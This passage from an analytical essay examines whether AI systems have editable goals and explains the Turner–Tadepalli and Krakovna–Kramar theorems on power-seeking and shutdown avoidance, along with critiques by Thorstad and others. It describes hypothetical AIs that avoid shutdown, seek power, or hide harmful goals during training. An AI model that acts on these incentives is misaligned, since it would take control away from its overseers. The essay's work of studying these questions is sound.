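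Messy systems aren't necessarily safe. Carlsmith points out that people are messy and still seek power. Some worries about AI goals also don't assume that a system has a separate slot for its goal. *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"* holds that most of the alignment problem is pointing powerful cognition at anything at all, but denies that a practical AI must be cleanly organised around one objective.

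### The cost of a replaceable goal

Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) gives a reason to expect training to produce systems without a goal slot. If a planner has a separate world model, planning method and reward function, an engineer can replace any one of them and keep the others. But the planner has to work out the consequences of many possible actions at every step, which takes a great deal of computation. Learning which actions tend to do well and building the results into a policy takes much less, but the policy may do very badly under a different reward.

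Training on a single reward can also limit what a network learns. Suppose a network is trained to find cheese in mazes where the colour of the walls never matters. It may never learn to represent colour, in which case no edit to its goal alone could send it to the nearest blue wall.

Millidge describes a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, with full separability at one end and people and neural networks at various points along it. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests that models trained on very broad data are good at pursuing any goal plausible in that data, which includes most goals a person might have. If so, a language model could pass the retargetability test for ordinary human goals and fail it for stranger ones.

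### The case against goal realism

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope draw a stronger conclusion in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They reject goal realism, the view that a goal is an inner cause that exists apart from the behaviour it explains. They defend goal reductionism, the view that talk about goals is a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. On this view, an AI learns many heuristics that apply in different contexts, and people may or may not find it useful to sum these up as a goal. They mainly argue against the claim that training will probably produce schemers because so many different goals would lead an AI to scheme. They think this argument appeals only to people who imagine that an AI has a slot for a goal, which training could fill with almost anything.

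Belrose and Pope quote Millidge on the drawbacks of separable goals, and they also argue that an inner objective might not matter much even if it existed. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation. A classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The result depends at least as much on what the language model proposes as on the goal of avoiding lawsuits that one might attribute to the system.

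A short calculation supports them. If the language model proposes a certain plan with probability p, the chance that it appears among N proposals is at most

N × p.

If the model generates 1,000 proposals, a plan that it suggests once in a billion attempts has at most a one in a million chance of being chosen. Blackmailing the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery might be such a plan. Belrose and Pope add that generating many more proposals would turn up plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than cunning ways to reduce lawsuits.

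This is a good reason not to infer a system's goal from the label on one of its parts. It is a weaker objection to the retargetability test, which depends on the outcomes the system brings about. An engineer could replace the lawsuit classifier with one that estimates cost and check whether the system then reliably produced cheap, workable plans. If it did, that would be evidence of retargetability. If it produced nonsense, the system would fail the test, whatever the engineer called the classifier.

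Belrose and Pope also discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at small black dots, which in its surroundings are usually flies. Fodor thought there had to be a definite answer to whether the frog is trying to catch flies or black dots. He attacked the theory of natural selection because selection couldn't favour one aim over the other when both led to the same snaps. Belrose and Pope reply that he was wrong to assume the frog has an inner goal with precise contents.

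If an experimenter changed the frog's brain so that it snapped at white dots, we might not be able to tell whether the edit had given it a new target or a false belief about what flies look like. But an inner state can affect behaviour even if nobody can say exactly what it represents, so the frog example counts more against the idea that goals are precise than against the idea that they are inner states.

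In a footnote, Belrose and Pope argue that behaviour is more basic than goals because an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in some possible scenario. A goal realist can accept this. When someone overwrites the grid path-finder's coordinates, its goal and its behaviour both change, and the coordinates still explain the moves.

The path-finder and the route table make the same moves from every square, but they behave differently after someone edits a few of their bits. If internal edits count as possible scenarios, a reductionist can treat the results of the retargetability test as facts about behaviour. The remaining disagreement would then be about what explains those results. In devaluation experiments, for example, changing how much a rat valued the food changed how often it pressed the lever. The pressing is behaviour, but the best explanation for the change refers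 to something inside the rat.

### Does compression produce goal slots?

The best reply to the claim that goal slots require too many resources relies on the same fact that Belrose and Pope use against the argument about schemers. They describe a network that learned four-digit addition from only 992 of the 100 million possible problems and did well on problems it hadn't seen. An enormous number of functions fit those 992 answers but get most of the others wrong, so someone counting functions would wrongly expect the network to fail. A comment on their essay explains that the network succeeded because more of the possible networks compute simple functions. Wentworth had predicted general-purpose search from the same premise.

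On this view, goal slots arise for the same reason that a network learns to add instead of memorising sums. Natural selection acts on whole animals and still produces distinct organs, so training a whole network at once might also produce distinct parts. The fact that engineers usually get better results this way than by joining separately trained parts is therefore not decisive evidence against goal slots.

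But compression alone doesn't favour a slot. A third program for the grid is "Go right to the edge, then up to the edge." It reaches the top right corner from any square by a shortest route, and it is shorter than the path-finder because it stores no coordinates. Changing its two directions can send it to any of the other three corners, but not to the remaining 165 squares. If a system only ever has one target, the most compact program may have the target built into every step. Wentworth's argument depends on targets that vary, as they do when a search splits a problem into parts. It therefore supports slots for subgoals more than a slot for one ultimate goal.

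Even if the argument is right, it can only make failing the test better evidence that a system has no goal, not make passing a requirement for having one. Suppose a system has a 50 percent chance of having a goal before it is tested, and 5 percent of systems without goals would pass. If 90 percent of systems with goals would pass, a failure lowers that chance to about 10 percent. If only half of them would pass, a failure lowers it to about 34 percent. Nobody knows whether the pass rate for trained networks with goals is closer to 90 or 50 percent.

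### Goals with no code of their own

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a different objection: nothing inside a system need recognisably correspond to its goal. They point out that two systems can seek cheese by completely different means, and that a single system can contain several ways to seek it. Philosophers call this multiple realisability.

The retargetability test applies to one system at a time, so differences in method between systems aren't a problem for it. Several methods within one system are more of a problem, because an edit to one may leave the others directed at the old target. This is probably part of why the maze-solving mouse went to real cheese more reliably than to a marked square. *The ground of optimization* gives a more extreme case, a tree whose leaf shape depends on a copy of the genes in every cell.

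Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that goals depend partly on the outside world, a view known as externalism. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Similarly, an astronaut who sets out for the Evening Star is going to Venus, even if she doesn't know that they are the same.

The mouse could still pass the test, because an edit that made it look for red things instead might send it just as competently to a tomato. Externalism shows that an experimenter can't always identify the target from the mouse's internals alone. Painting the cheese blue would also change where the mouse went, without any internal edit.

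A harder case is a warehouse cart that follows a painted line to the loading dock. It reliably reaches the dock, even after someone nudges it off course, but nothing inside it represents the dock. The easy way to redirect it is to repaint the line. The cart fails the test because the line on the floor determines its destination. That result seems right if the question is whether the cart itself has the goal, but wrong if it is where the cart will go.

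Rajcic and Søgaard claim that goals may have no distinct internal code. In support, they cite El-Gaby and colleagues, who recorded from mice and found brain cells that track how far the animal has progressed through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that mice can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. But a signal that the mouse is halfway to its goal doesn't specify where the goal is, so something else in the mouse or its surroundings has to.

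Rajcic and Søgaard's own evidence comes from the experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, in which classifiers couldn't tell from the raw weights which of two tasks a network had learned. Each task was to separate two clusters of points, but the clusters' centres and spreads differed between the tasks. They chose tasks that a straight line could solve so that training would always succeed. Linear and non-linear classifiers did equally badly. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this failure may reflect the classifiers' limits, but they mainly attribute it to multiple realisability.

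The result doesn't show that the weights lack this information. A network's weights determine all its outputs, so unless a single rule solves both tasks, the weights must differ in a way that reflects the task. A classifier given each network's outputs on a fixed set of points, instead of its weights, would probably solve the problem easily.

Failing to decode a goal from raw weights is also very different from failing to redirect a system by editing it. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and that it has learned either to multiply by 6 or to multiply by −6. The possible weights include:

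| Task | Examples of (a, b) |
|---|---|
| Multiply by 6 | (2, 3) and (−2, −3) |
| Multiply by −6 | (2, −3) and (−2, 3) |

If one plots these four pairs on a graph, no straight line separates the two tasks, so a linear classifier can't learn to tell them apart perfectly. Yet reversing the sign of b switches any of these networks to the other task. The same edit works on all four, although the networks that share a task have no weight in common. (Neither multiplying a number nor sorting points is much of a goal, which is another reason not to conclude too much from the experiment.)

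Arghal and colleagues' probe of a language-model agent placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average, even on 15 × 15 grids, but their edits to single layers never redirected the agent. A small edit that works may still exist. One can read all the rules of the rook-and-king program and see that none of them holds a replaceable goal, but when a trained network fails the test, it usually means only that nobody has found the right edit.

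### Three responses to a failed test

The simplest response is to draw conclusions only when a system passes the test. A system that passes has the capacity to hold goals, while one that fails may or may not have a goal. This avoids every counterexample so far, but it means the test can't show that a system has no goals, which is often what a safety researcher would most like to show. A messy agent that sought power as people do could fail the test however researchers tried to redirect it.

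Another response is to make retargetability a matter of degree. One could divide the size of an edit by the competence that survives it:

cost of redirection = (size of edit ÷ size of a new system) ÷ share of competence kept.

The grid programs show how this would work. Suppose an experimenter wants to send each one from the top right corner to the bottom left, counts a new 338-bit table as a new system, and measures competence by the average length of the routes:

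| Edit | Size of edit | Competence kept | Cost of redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the path-finder's coordinates | 8 bits | 100% | 0.02 |
| Reverse the table's entries along two edges | 48 bits | 52% | 0.27 |
| Rewrite the table except for the two corners | 334 bits | 100% | 0.99 |

The experimenter would find the smallest edit that redirects the system to each target, then average the sizes of these edits over many targets to get a score. This approach is consistent with Carlsmith's spectrum and Millidge's trade-off, and it doesn't require a yes-or-no answer in borderline cases. But the score depends on which targets the experimenter includes and how they measure the size of an edit.

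A graded score also loses the yes-or-no answer that made the test attractive. It makes more sense as a measure of how separable a goal is from the skills that serve it than as a measure of how much of a goal a system has. On the second reading, a mediocre planner that accepts any target would have more of a goal than the endgame program that never misses a win, which is the same odd result as with Stockfish. *The ground of optimization* measures robustness separately, as how much disturbance a system can absorb and still reach its target. The endgame program is robust to anything a lone king can do, but hardly retargetable at all.

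The third option is to return to a behavioural definition. The measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed would give the endgame program a high score for pursuing wins. But under such a definition, one can no longer distinguish a stored routine from a planner until they face a situation in which they behave differently.

Rajcic and Søgaard find problems with behavioural definitions too. The mouse's behaviour may not show whether it is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. And if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, wandering at random serves the goal of reaching the black hole as well as any plan could. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations. They accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

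Anyone can read the rook-and-king program's rules and work out what it will do in a new position, so very little is lost by relying on its behaviour. Much more is lost with a trained network. Belrose and Pope expect an AI to pursue the kinds of goals that its training data illustrates, but they acknowledge that the data may contain conflicting patterns and that nobody knows which will dominate in unfamiliar situations. Researchers can't test every such situation in advance, so even if a goal is only a pattern in the network's behaviour, they would still have reason to look inside it.

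## Retargetability and the tendency to seek power

A training procedure can be easy to redirect even if the systems it produces are not. An engineer could use one procedure to train a route table for each corner of a grid by changing the reward, but every finished table would fail the retargetability test. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved that a procedure that can be redirected in this way favours the larger of two sets of outcomes under most of its settings. An agent can usually reach more outcomes if it stays alive and keeps its resources, so they argued that sufficiently advanced training will tend to produce agents that seek power.

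### Power as the ability to reach many goals

The theorem grew out of a dispute about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would want the same means, such as money or not being switched off. Sceptics thought this idea attributed human instincts to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) treated the question mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which reached its published form in 2021.

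They modelled the agent's world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and actions that lead from one state to another. In their main example, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down, and it can't undo its choice. The room on the right has two squares where the agent can stay for ever, and the room on the left has one.

They defined the power of a state s as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well the agent could do from then on:

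POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

Here V\*(s) is the total reward under the best possible policy, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before, and R(s) is the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down collects the same reward forever, which is ½ on average, so its power is ½. An agent on one of the two squares on the right can collect the higher of two rewards forever, which is ⅔ on average, so its power is ⅔.

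Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with suitable symmetries, most reward functions make it best to keep more options open. "Most" here means that if you list all the ways of reassigning any reward function's rewards to different states, at least as many favour the action with more options as favour the action with fewer. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward also tends to avoid shutdown, because shutdown leaves it only one state to settle in.

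This theorem covers only optimal policies, which no other policy can beat. Trained agents are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and the 2022 paper removed the optimality requirement.

### Three outcomes and six orderings

Turner and Tadepalli explain the idea with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and ends the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the player picks the best one. There are six possible orders:

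| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survival |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survival |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survival |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survival |

Death has the highest number in two of the six orderings and survival in four. This is because survival covers two of the three outcomes, and it doesn't depend on a fear of ghosts.

To generalise this, let θ be the parameter that determines what a procedure chooses. In Pac-Man, θ is the list of three utilities. The orbit of θ contains every version of it that someone can make by permuting its entries:

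orbit(θ) = {φ · θ : φ is a permutation}.

The table above shows the whole orbit of (10, 5, 0). The orbit of (1, 0, 0) has only three members, because swapping the two zeros changes nothing. An orbit includes only lists that the procedure accepts as settings.

Let f(X | θ) be the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in the set X when its setting is θ. Call the set containing only the ghost A, and the set containing the cherry and the apple B. The procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if there is a single permutation φ such that, for every θ,

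if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φ · θ) < f(B | φ · θ).

One fixed shuffle of the entries reverses every preference for A. In Pac-Man, this shuffle swaps the utilities of the ghost and the cherry, so if the ghost had the highest utility before the swap, the cherry has it afterward.

A procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, there are n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions:

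1. Applied to any setting in the orbit that favours A, each permutation gives a setting that favours B.
2. The procedure accepts each of the resulting settings.
3. Two different permutations never give the same setting, even when they start from different settings that favour A.

The last condition prevents double counting. Without it, swapping might turn two settings that favour death into the same setting that favours survival, and counting swaps would then overstate the number of settings that favour survival.

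### The counting argument

The theorem is that if a procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

To prove it, take any orbit. Let O_A be the set of its members that favour A and O_B the set of those that favour B. Applying φ₁ to everything in O_A gives a new set, φ₁O_A. By the first two conditions, this set lies entirely inside O_B. It has as many members as O_A, because a permutation can always be undone and so never merges two settings into one. The same is true of φ₂O_A and the rest. By the third condition, none of these n sets overlap. They all fit inside O_B side by side, so

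|O_B| ≥ |φ₁O_A| + … + |φₙO_A| = n × |O_A|.

Among the settings that favour one side or the other, the share that favours B is therefore

|O_B| / (|O_A| + |O_B|) ≥ n/(n + 1).

Pac-Man is two-fold retargetable from death to survival because two permutations, swapping ghost with cherry and swapping ghost with apple, together turn the two death orderings into the four survival orderings. The theorem guarantees that at least ⅔ of the orderings favour survival, and exactly four of the six do. If survival led to 500 final outcomes instead of two, at least 500 of every 501 settings (99.8 percent) would favour it. Turner and colleagues had asked in their earlier paper whether more permutations guarantee a stronger tendency, and the new theorem shows that they do.

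### First moves and first rooms in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli then applied the theorem to Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game was hard for AI systems for years because its rewards are rare.

They began with the player's first action, which can be up, down, left, right or jump. Suppose each action has its own reward and the agent picks the action with the highest reward. If the agent prefers "down", swapping the reward for "down" with the reward for any of the other four actions makes the agent prefer that action instead, so the procedure is four-fold retargetable. If the five rewards all differ, they can be ordered in 120 ways, and the agent picks "down" in 24 of them and another action in the other 96. The same four-fold result holds for a simple learning algorithm that tries the actions,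 estimates their rewards and then sticks with the best.

More settings favour the larger set of actions here, but this has little to do with power. If an agent will die unless its first move is "down", one that cares only about rewards attached to first moves will die under most settings. An agent whose rewards depend on where it ends up will go down under most settings, because most of them favour survival. The theorem applies to both agents, but only the second shows anything like a tendency to preserve itself.

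So the more relevant case is whether the agent leaves the first room. Suppose it is rewarded for what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if it has left the room, because it could be in many places with many combinations of items. An agent that could work out how to reach any screen, and picked the best, would leave under the great majority of settings.

Real agents have to learn how to leave the first room. Turner and Tadepalli considered a reward that adds a fixed number of points for each kind of item the agent holds at the end. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the room, whatever the points are. Nothing outside the room affects what it learns, so permuting the points among the kinds of item can't make it leave. The training procedure therefore isn't retargetable away from the room.

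Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which has a sword. If the agent it trains stays in the first room for the key, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping their values makes the agent leave to fetch the sword. Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that returns to places it has already found and explores from there, can discover many more combinations of items, so Turner and Tadepalli expected it to be even more retargetable. They speculated that better training algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that these algorithms impress people partly because changing the reward can produce such different results.

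### A property of procedures

The word "retargetable" has two meanings here. Turner and Tadepalli use it to describe the process that trains a policy, and they attribute power-seeking to the policy that process produces. The retargetability test instead concerns a small internal edit to a finished system.

Either property can occur without the other. The procedure that trains route tables is parametrically retargetable, but its tables fail the test. Conversely, a programmer might ignore all instructions and always write the path-finder with the coordinates of the top right corner. The path-finder would pass the test because anyone can overwrite its coordinates, but changing the programmer's instructions would not change the target. The two properties coincide only when the parameter is stored inside the system, as in an agent that keeps its list of utilities in memory and consults it before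 each choice.

Parametric retargetability also demands much less of whatever does the choosing. Here is how several procedures behave across the six orderings in Pac-Man:

| How the procedure chooses | Favours survival | Favours death | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| At random among all three outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
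| Always the ghost | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Always the cherry | 6 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that seeks the worst outcome survives as often as one that seeks the best, because the lowest utility is also twice as likely to fall on survival as on death. The procedure that chooses at random among all three outcomes ignores the utilities and survives with probability ⅔ under every setting, so it never favours death. The definition requires only that permutations reverse preferences for death, and this procedure has none to reverse. It is therefore trivially retargetable, but nobody would say that it has a goal.

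A procedure that always picks the ghost is Turner and Tadepalli's example of one that isn't retargetable, because no permutation makes it pick anything else. A procedure that always picked the cherry would be just as rigid, but it would satisfy the definition of retargetability from death to survival, because it has no preference for death that would need reversing. So a procedure can be parametrically retargetable without having a goal, or even a parameter that affects what it does.

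### From the theorem to trained systems

A prediction that trained AI systems will seek power needs four further premises:

- The reward shapes the target that the system learns.
- Gaining power opens up more of the outcomes that the system could aim for.
- Real training resembles a random draw from the orbit.
- The learned behaviour carries over to situations that training didn't cover.

Turner once drew strong conclusions from the theorems. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he predicted that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Turner and Tadepalli were more careful, and wrote that their results don't prove that anyone will build such an AI. They listed exceptions: the AI might share human interests, its decisions might not be retargetable, or its decisions might be retargetable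 only over single actions, like the first move in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Does the reward become the target?

By 2024 Turner had turned against much of this work, mainly because of the premise about reward. He argued that in common training algorithms, the reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network. That doesn't mean the network will try to obtain reward, just as training a dog with biscuits doesn't mean it will care only about biscuits. He thought his paper on optimal policies made this mistake badly and the later one less so, and because of it he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the theorems.

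Some systems plan explicitly for reward, so his criticism doesn't cover every design. The theorem can hold even if the criticism is correct, because it requires only that permuting the reward changes what training produces in the right way, regardless of the resulting agent's goals. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that different rewards would instil different internal goals, much as changing which activities trigger reward in a person's brain would presumably change their priorities.

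That is plausible for large changes of reward, but the theorem requires particular swaps to reverse particular choices. The maze-solving mouse shows how this requirement can fail. The cheese and the corner were so close together in training that rewarding the mouse for reaching one instead of the other might have produced much the same mouse, with the same mixture of attractions.

### Does power open up more outcomes?

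In Pac-Man, most orderings favour survival because it leads to two outcomes and death leads to one. But this count depends on what someone decides to treat as one outcome. If there were three ghosts, and being caught by each counted separately, death would lead to three outcomes and most orderings would favour it.

The philosopher David Thorstad turns this into an objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In each state the agent might be doing something harmless, such as counting sheep. Suppose an agent can settle in any of nine ordinary states or shut down, and all ten states have different rewards. Shutdown is best in a tenth of the possible reward orderings. If 91 Dreamland states replace the shutdown state, there are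 100 states in total, and the best one is in Dreamland in 91 percent of the orderings.

Thorstad thinks this leaves a defender of the theorems with two unattractive options. If agents would enter Dreamland, engineers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would instead recognise that all the Dreamland states are much the same, and treat them like ordinary shutdown, then counting states doesn't predict what it will do, and shutdown being a single state isn't a good reason to expect agents to avoid it.

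A defender can take the second option and count only differences that matter to the agent. The reward for items in Montezuma's Revenge already works this way. If an engineer split one screen into 91 versions that differed by a single pixel, the agent would hold the same items in each, so no reward would change. This answers the trick with Dreamland, but the result then depends on which features the agent cares about, and the theorem doesn't supply those.

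The best action can also reduce an agent's options. For example, a driver on a one-way street with four parking spaces has the most options at the first space, since all four are still reachable. But if the spaces differ in value and the driver wants to park for good, the best space is further on in three-quarters of the possible rankings of the spaces by value. Most reward functions therefore favour driving past the first space, even though this gives up an option. Turner and colleagues give their own example of an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions, and they warn that their result about long-run reward shows where agents tend to end up, not how they get there.

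### Keeping options open and taking power from people

Power in these theorems is the ability to achieve many different goals, so an agent could seek it in order to save whales. Thorstad accepts that artificial agents would probably seek power in this sense, but points out that the fear is instead about agents that permanently take power from humanity. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but acknowledged that nobody yet understood formally if, when or why policies that seek power would disempower others.

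The gap is wide because agents have more than one goal. Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that a tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why an AI already trying to disempower people would be hard to stop, but not why it would try to disempower them.

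Thorstad also draws on *Instrumental Divergence*, a paper by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Gallow found that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options, but argued that disempowering humans might close options off, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. An agent could also tend to keep its options available without tending to make them as secure as possible.

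Whether an agent seeks power may depend on how much it could gain. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a version of instrumental convergence but notes limits on how far it predicts behaviour. It argues that the prediction is more useful if future agents will have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. A slightly larger budget may not be worth a fight, but control over everything would help with nearly any goal and would also remove the people who might punish the agent for taking it. This makes the theorems more relevant to a very powerful AI than to the agents in Pac-Man, but showing that the AI would accept the harm to people still requires an argument about its other goals.

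### Is training a draw from the orbit?

The theorem counts every member of an orbit once, but training may produce some members far more often than others. Suppose training yields each of the two death orderings in Pac-Man 49 percent of the time and each of the four survival orderings half a percent of the time. The player then survives in only 2 percent of runs, which does not contradict the theorem.

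Turner and colleagues saw this problem in their first paper. They wrote that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so not all the permutations are equally likely in practice, but that it might still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. An artificial example shows how little the count may matter. An agent can stop a game at any of a million steps and is rewarded for stopping at one particular step. At step 436, the agent does better by continuing under 99.96 percent of the possible rewards, but an engineer who wants it to stop there can reward it for doing so.

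Thorstad makes the same objection with a human example. Suppose he can help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. The four values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of these make a crime the best choice. It doesn't follow that he nearly became a criminal, or that his good behaviour would be luckier if a fourth crime were available. An agent acts on the values it has, and other permutations matter only if its training could easily have produced them.

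He expects advanced AI to learn values well enough to make such permutations unlikely. As evidence, he told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about what a system would do. In his dissertation, Turner had already answered the suggestion that a clever enough AI would know what people want. He pointed out that the AI might know this and still not be trying to do it.

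Belrose and Pope's objection to counting arguments about scheming applies here too, since counting possible functions would lead us to expect, wrongly, that a network can't learn addition from examples. Turner came to agree with them, and described his two papers as counting arguments that were irrelevant to what training produces. He still thought it could be very dangerous to train an AI for a long time to pursue outcomes in many environments. But people would then be training for autonomy directly, so we could expect it without counting possible goals.

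Defenders of counting arguments sometimes reply that the count is only a starting point, and that if very few possible goals are safe, one should ask whether training does enough to produce a safe one. That is reasonable, but the count can be a very poor guide even to how hard it is for training to do so. Most possible DNA sequences that would make an animal as clever as a mouse presumably don't give it legs, yet evolution produced legs without great difficulty.

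The better replies give reasons why training would favour power-seeking in particular. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an AI with harmful long-term goals would behave well during training as long as it expected supervisors to penalise misbehaviour. The high rewards it earned would then reinforce the harmful goals that led it to behave well. If that is right, training wouldn't remove such goals, however carefully the designers chose the reward. The argument assumes that the AI already has such a goal.

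Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) doesn't rest on counting either. Because power is useful for pursuing objectives, he expects by default that an AI which plans strategically in pursuit of a problematic objective will have an incentive to seek power. But he takes seriously the possibility that training AI systems not to seek power isn't especially hard. People seek power partly because evolution often selected for it, whereas AI developers would be trying to prevent it.

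Gallow's work suggests that some such assumptions are unavoidable. According to Thorstad, Gallow shows that without substantive assumptions about what agents want, very few means are useful for most goals, and power in any worrying sense isn't one of them. But *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* points out that a result that depends on substantial assumptions about goals or the environment gives only limited support to the claim that power is useful across a wide range of goals and environments.

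### Shutdown in an unfamiliar situation

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for training in the mathematics. They start with the set of all goals that would have made the agent behave as it did in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent is trained with a reward for reaching a coin that is always at the end of the level. It would behave the same way in training whether its goal was to reach the coin or the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

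Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that the agent enters a situation where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Training didn't cover these new states, so permuting their rewards gives another goal that fits the training equally well. Every goal in an orbit of such permutations is therefore one the agent might have learned.

The next step is to show that a swap can reverse a preference for shutdown. The agent collects the reward for shutdown once, but it can collect the reward for some other states repeatedly. Let r_off be the reward for shutting down, r the reward for a state that the agent can revisit, and V the number of visits, with later ones counting for less. If each step counts for 0.9 times the one before and the agent can go straight to the state and stay there, then

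V = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

If shutdown is the best choice, r_off must be at least V × r, and so greater than r. Swapping the two rewards makes the other state the better choice, because it then earns V × r_off while shutdown earns only r. For example, if V is 10, a shutdown reward of 5 beats a reward of 0.4 in the other state, where ten visits earn only 4. After the swap, shutdown earns 0.4 and the other state earns 50.

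Each state that the agent can revisit often enough provides one such swap, and each swap puts the high reward in a different place. With n of these states, the agent's choice is n-fold retargetable away from shutdown. By Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training then favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90 percent for nine states.

This improves on permuting the designers' reward because it doesn't change anything that training tested. Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions it still depends on: the agent learns a goal, every goal that fits the training is equally likely, the states and actions are finite, rewards are never negative, the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, and the new situation is cut off from everything the agent saw in training.

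Some of these conditions matter a lot. If every state had a reward of −1, carrying on for ever would be worth −10 and shutting down would be worth −1, so the agent would shut down. The shutdown state also has to be new to the agent. If the agent had often shut down in training, that experience would have restricted the reward for doing so, and a swap might give a goal that no longer fits the training.

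The weakest assumption is that all the goals that fit an agent's training are equally likely. This makes the agent's goals in new situations unrelated to its goals in familiar ones. In CoinRun, however, the agent kept running to the end of the level as it had in training, even when the coin was elsewhere. A network that learned to accept shutdown in many settings might likewise accept it in new ones.

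Experiments could replace the equal weights with measured ones. Researchers could train many agents on rewards that designers would realistically choose, put each agent in unfamiliar surroundings where it can shut down or carry on, and count how many carry on. They could then edit the agents in a separate experiment. Only this second experiment would bear on whether the agents have goals, which Krakovna and Kramar's theorem assumes.
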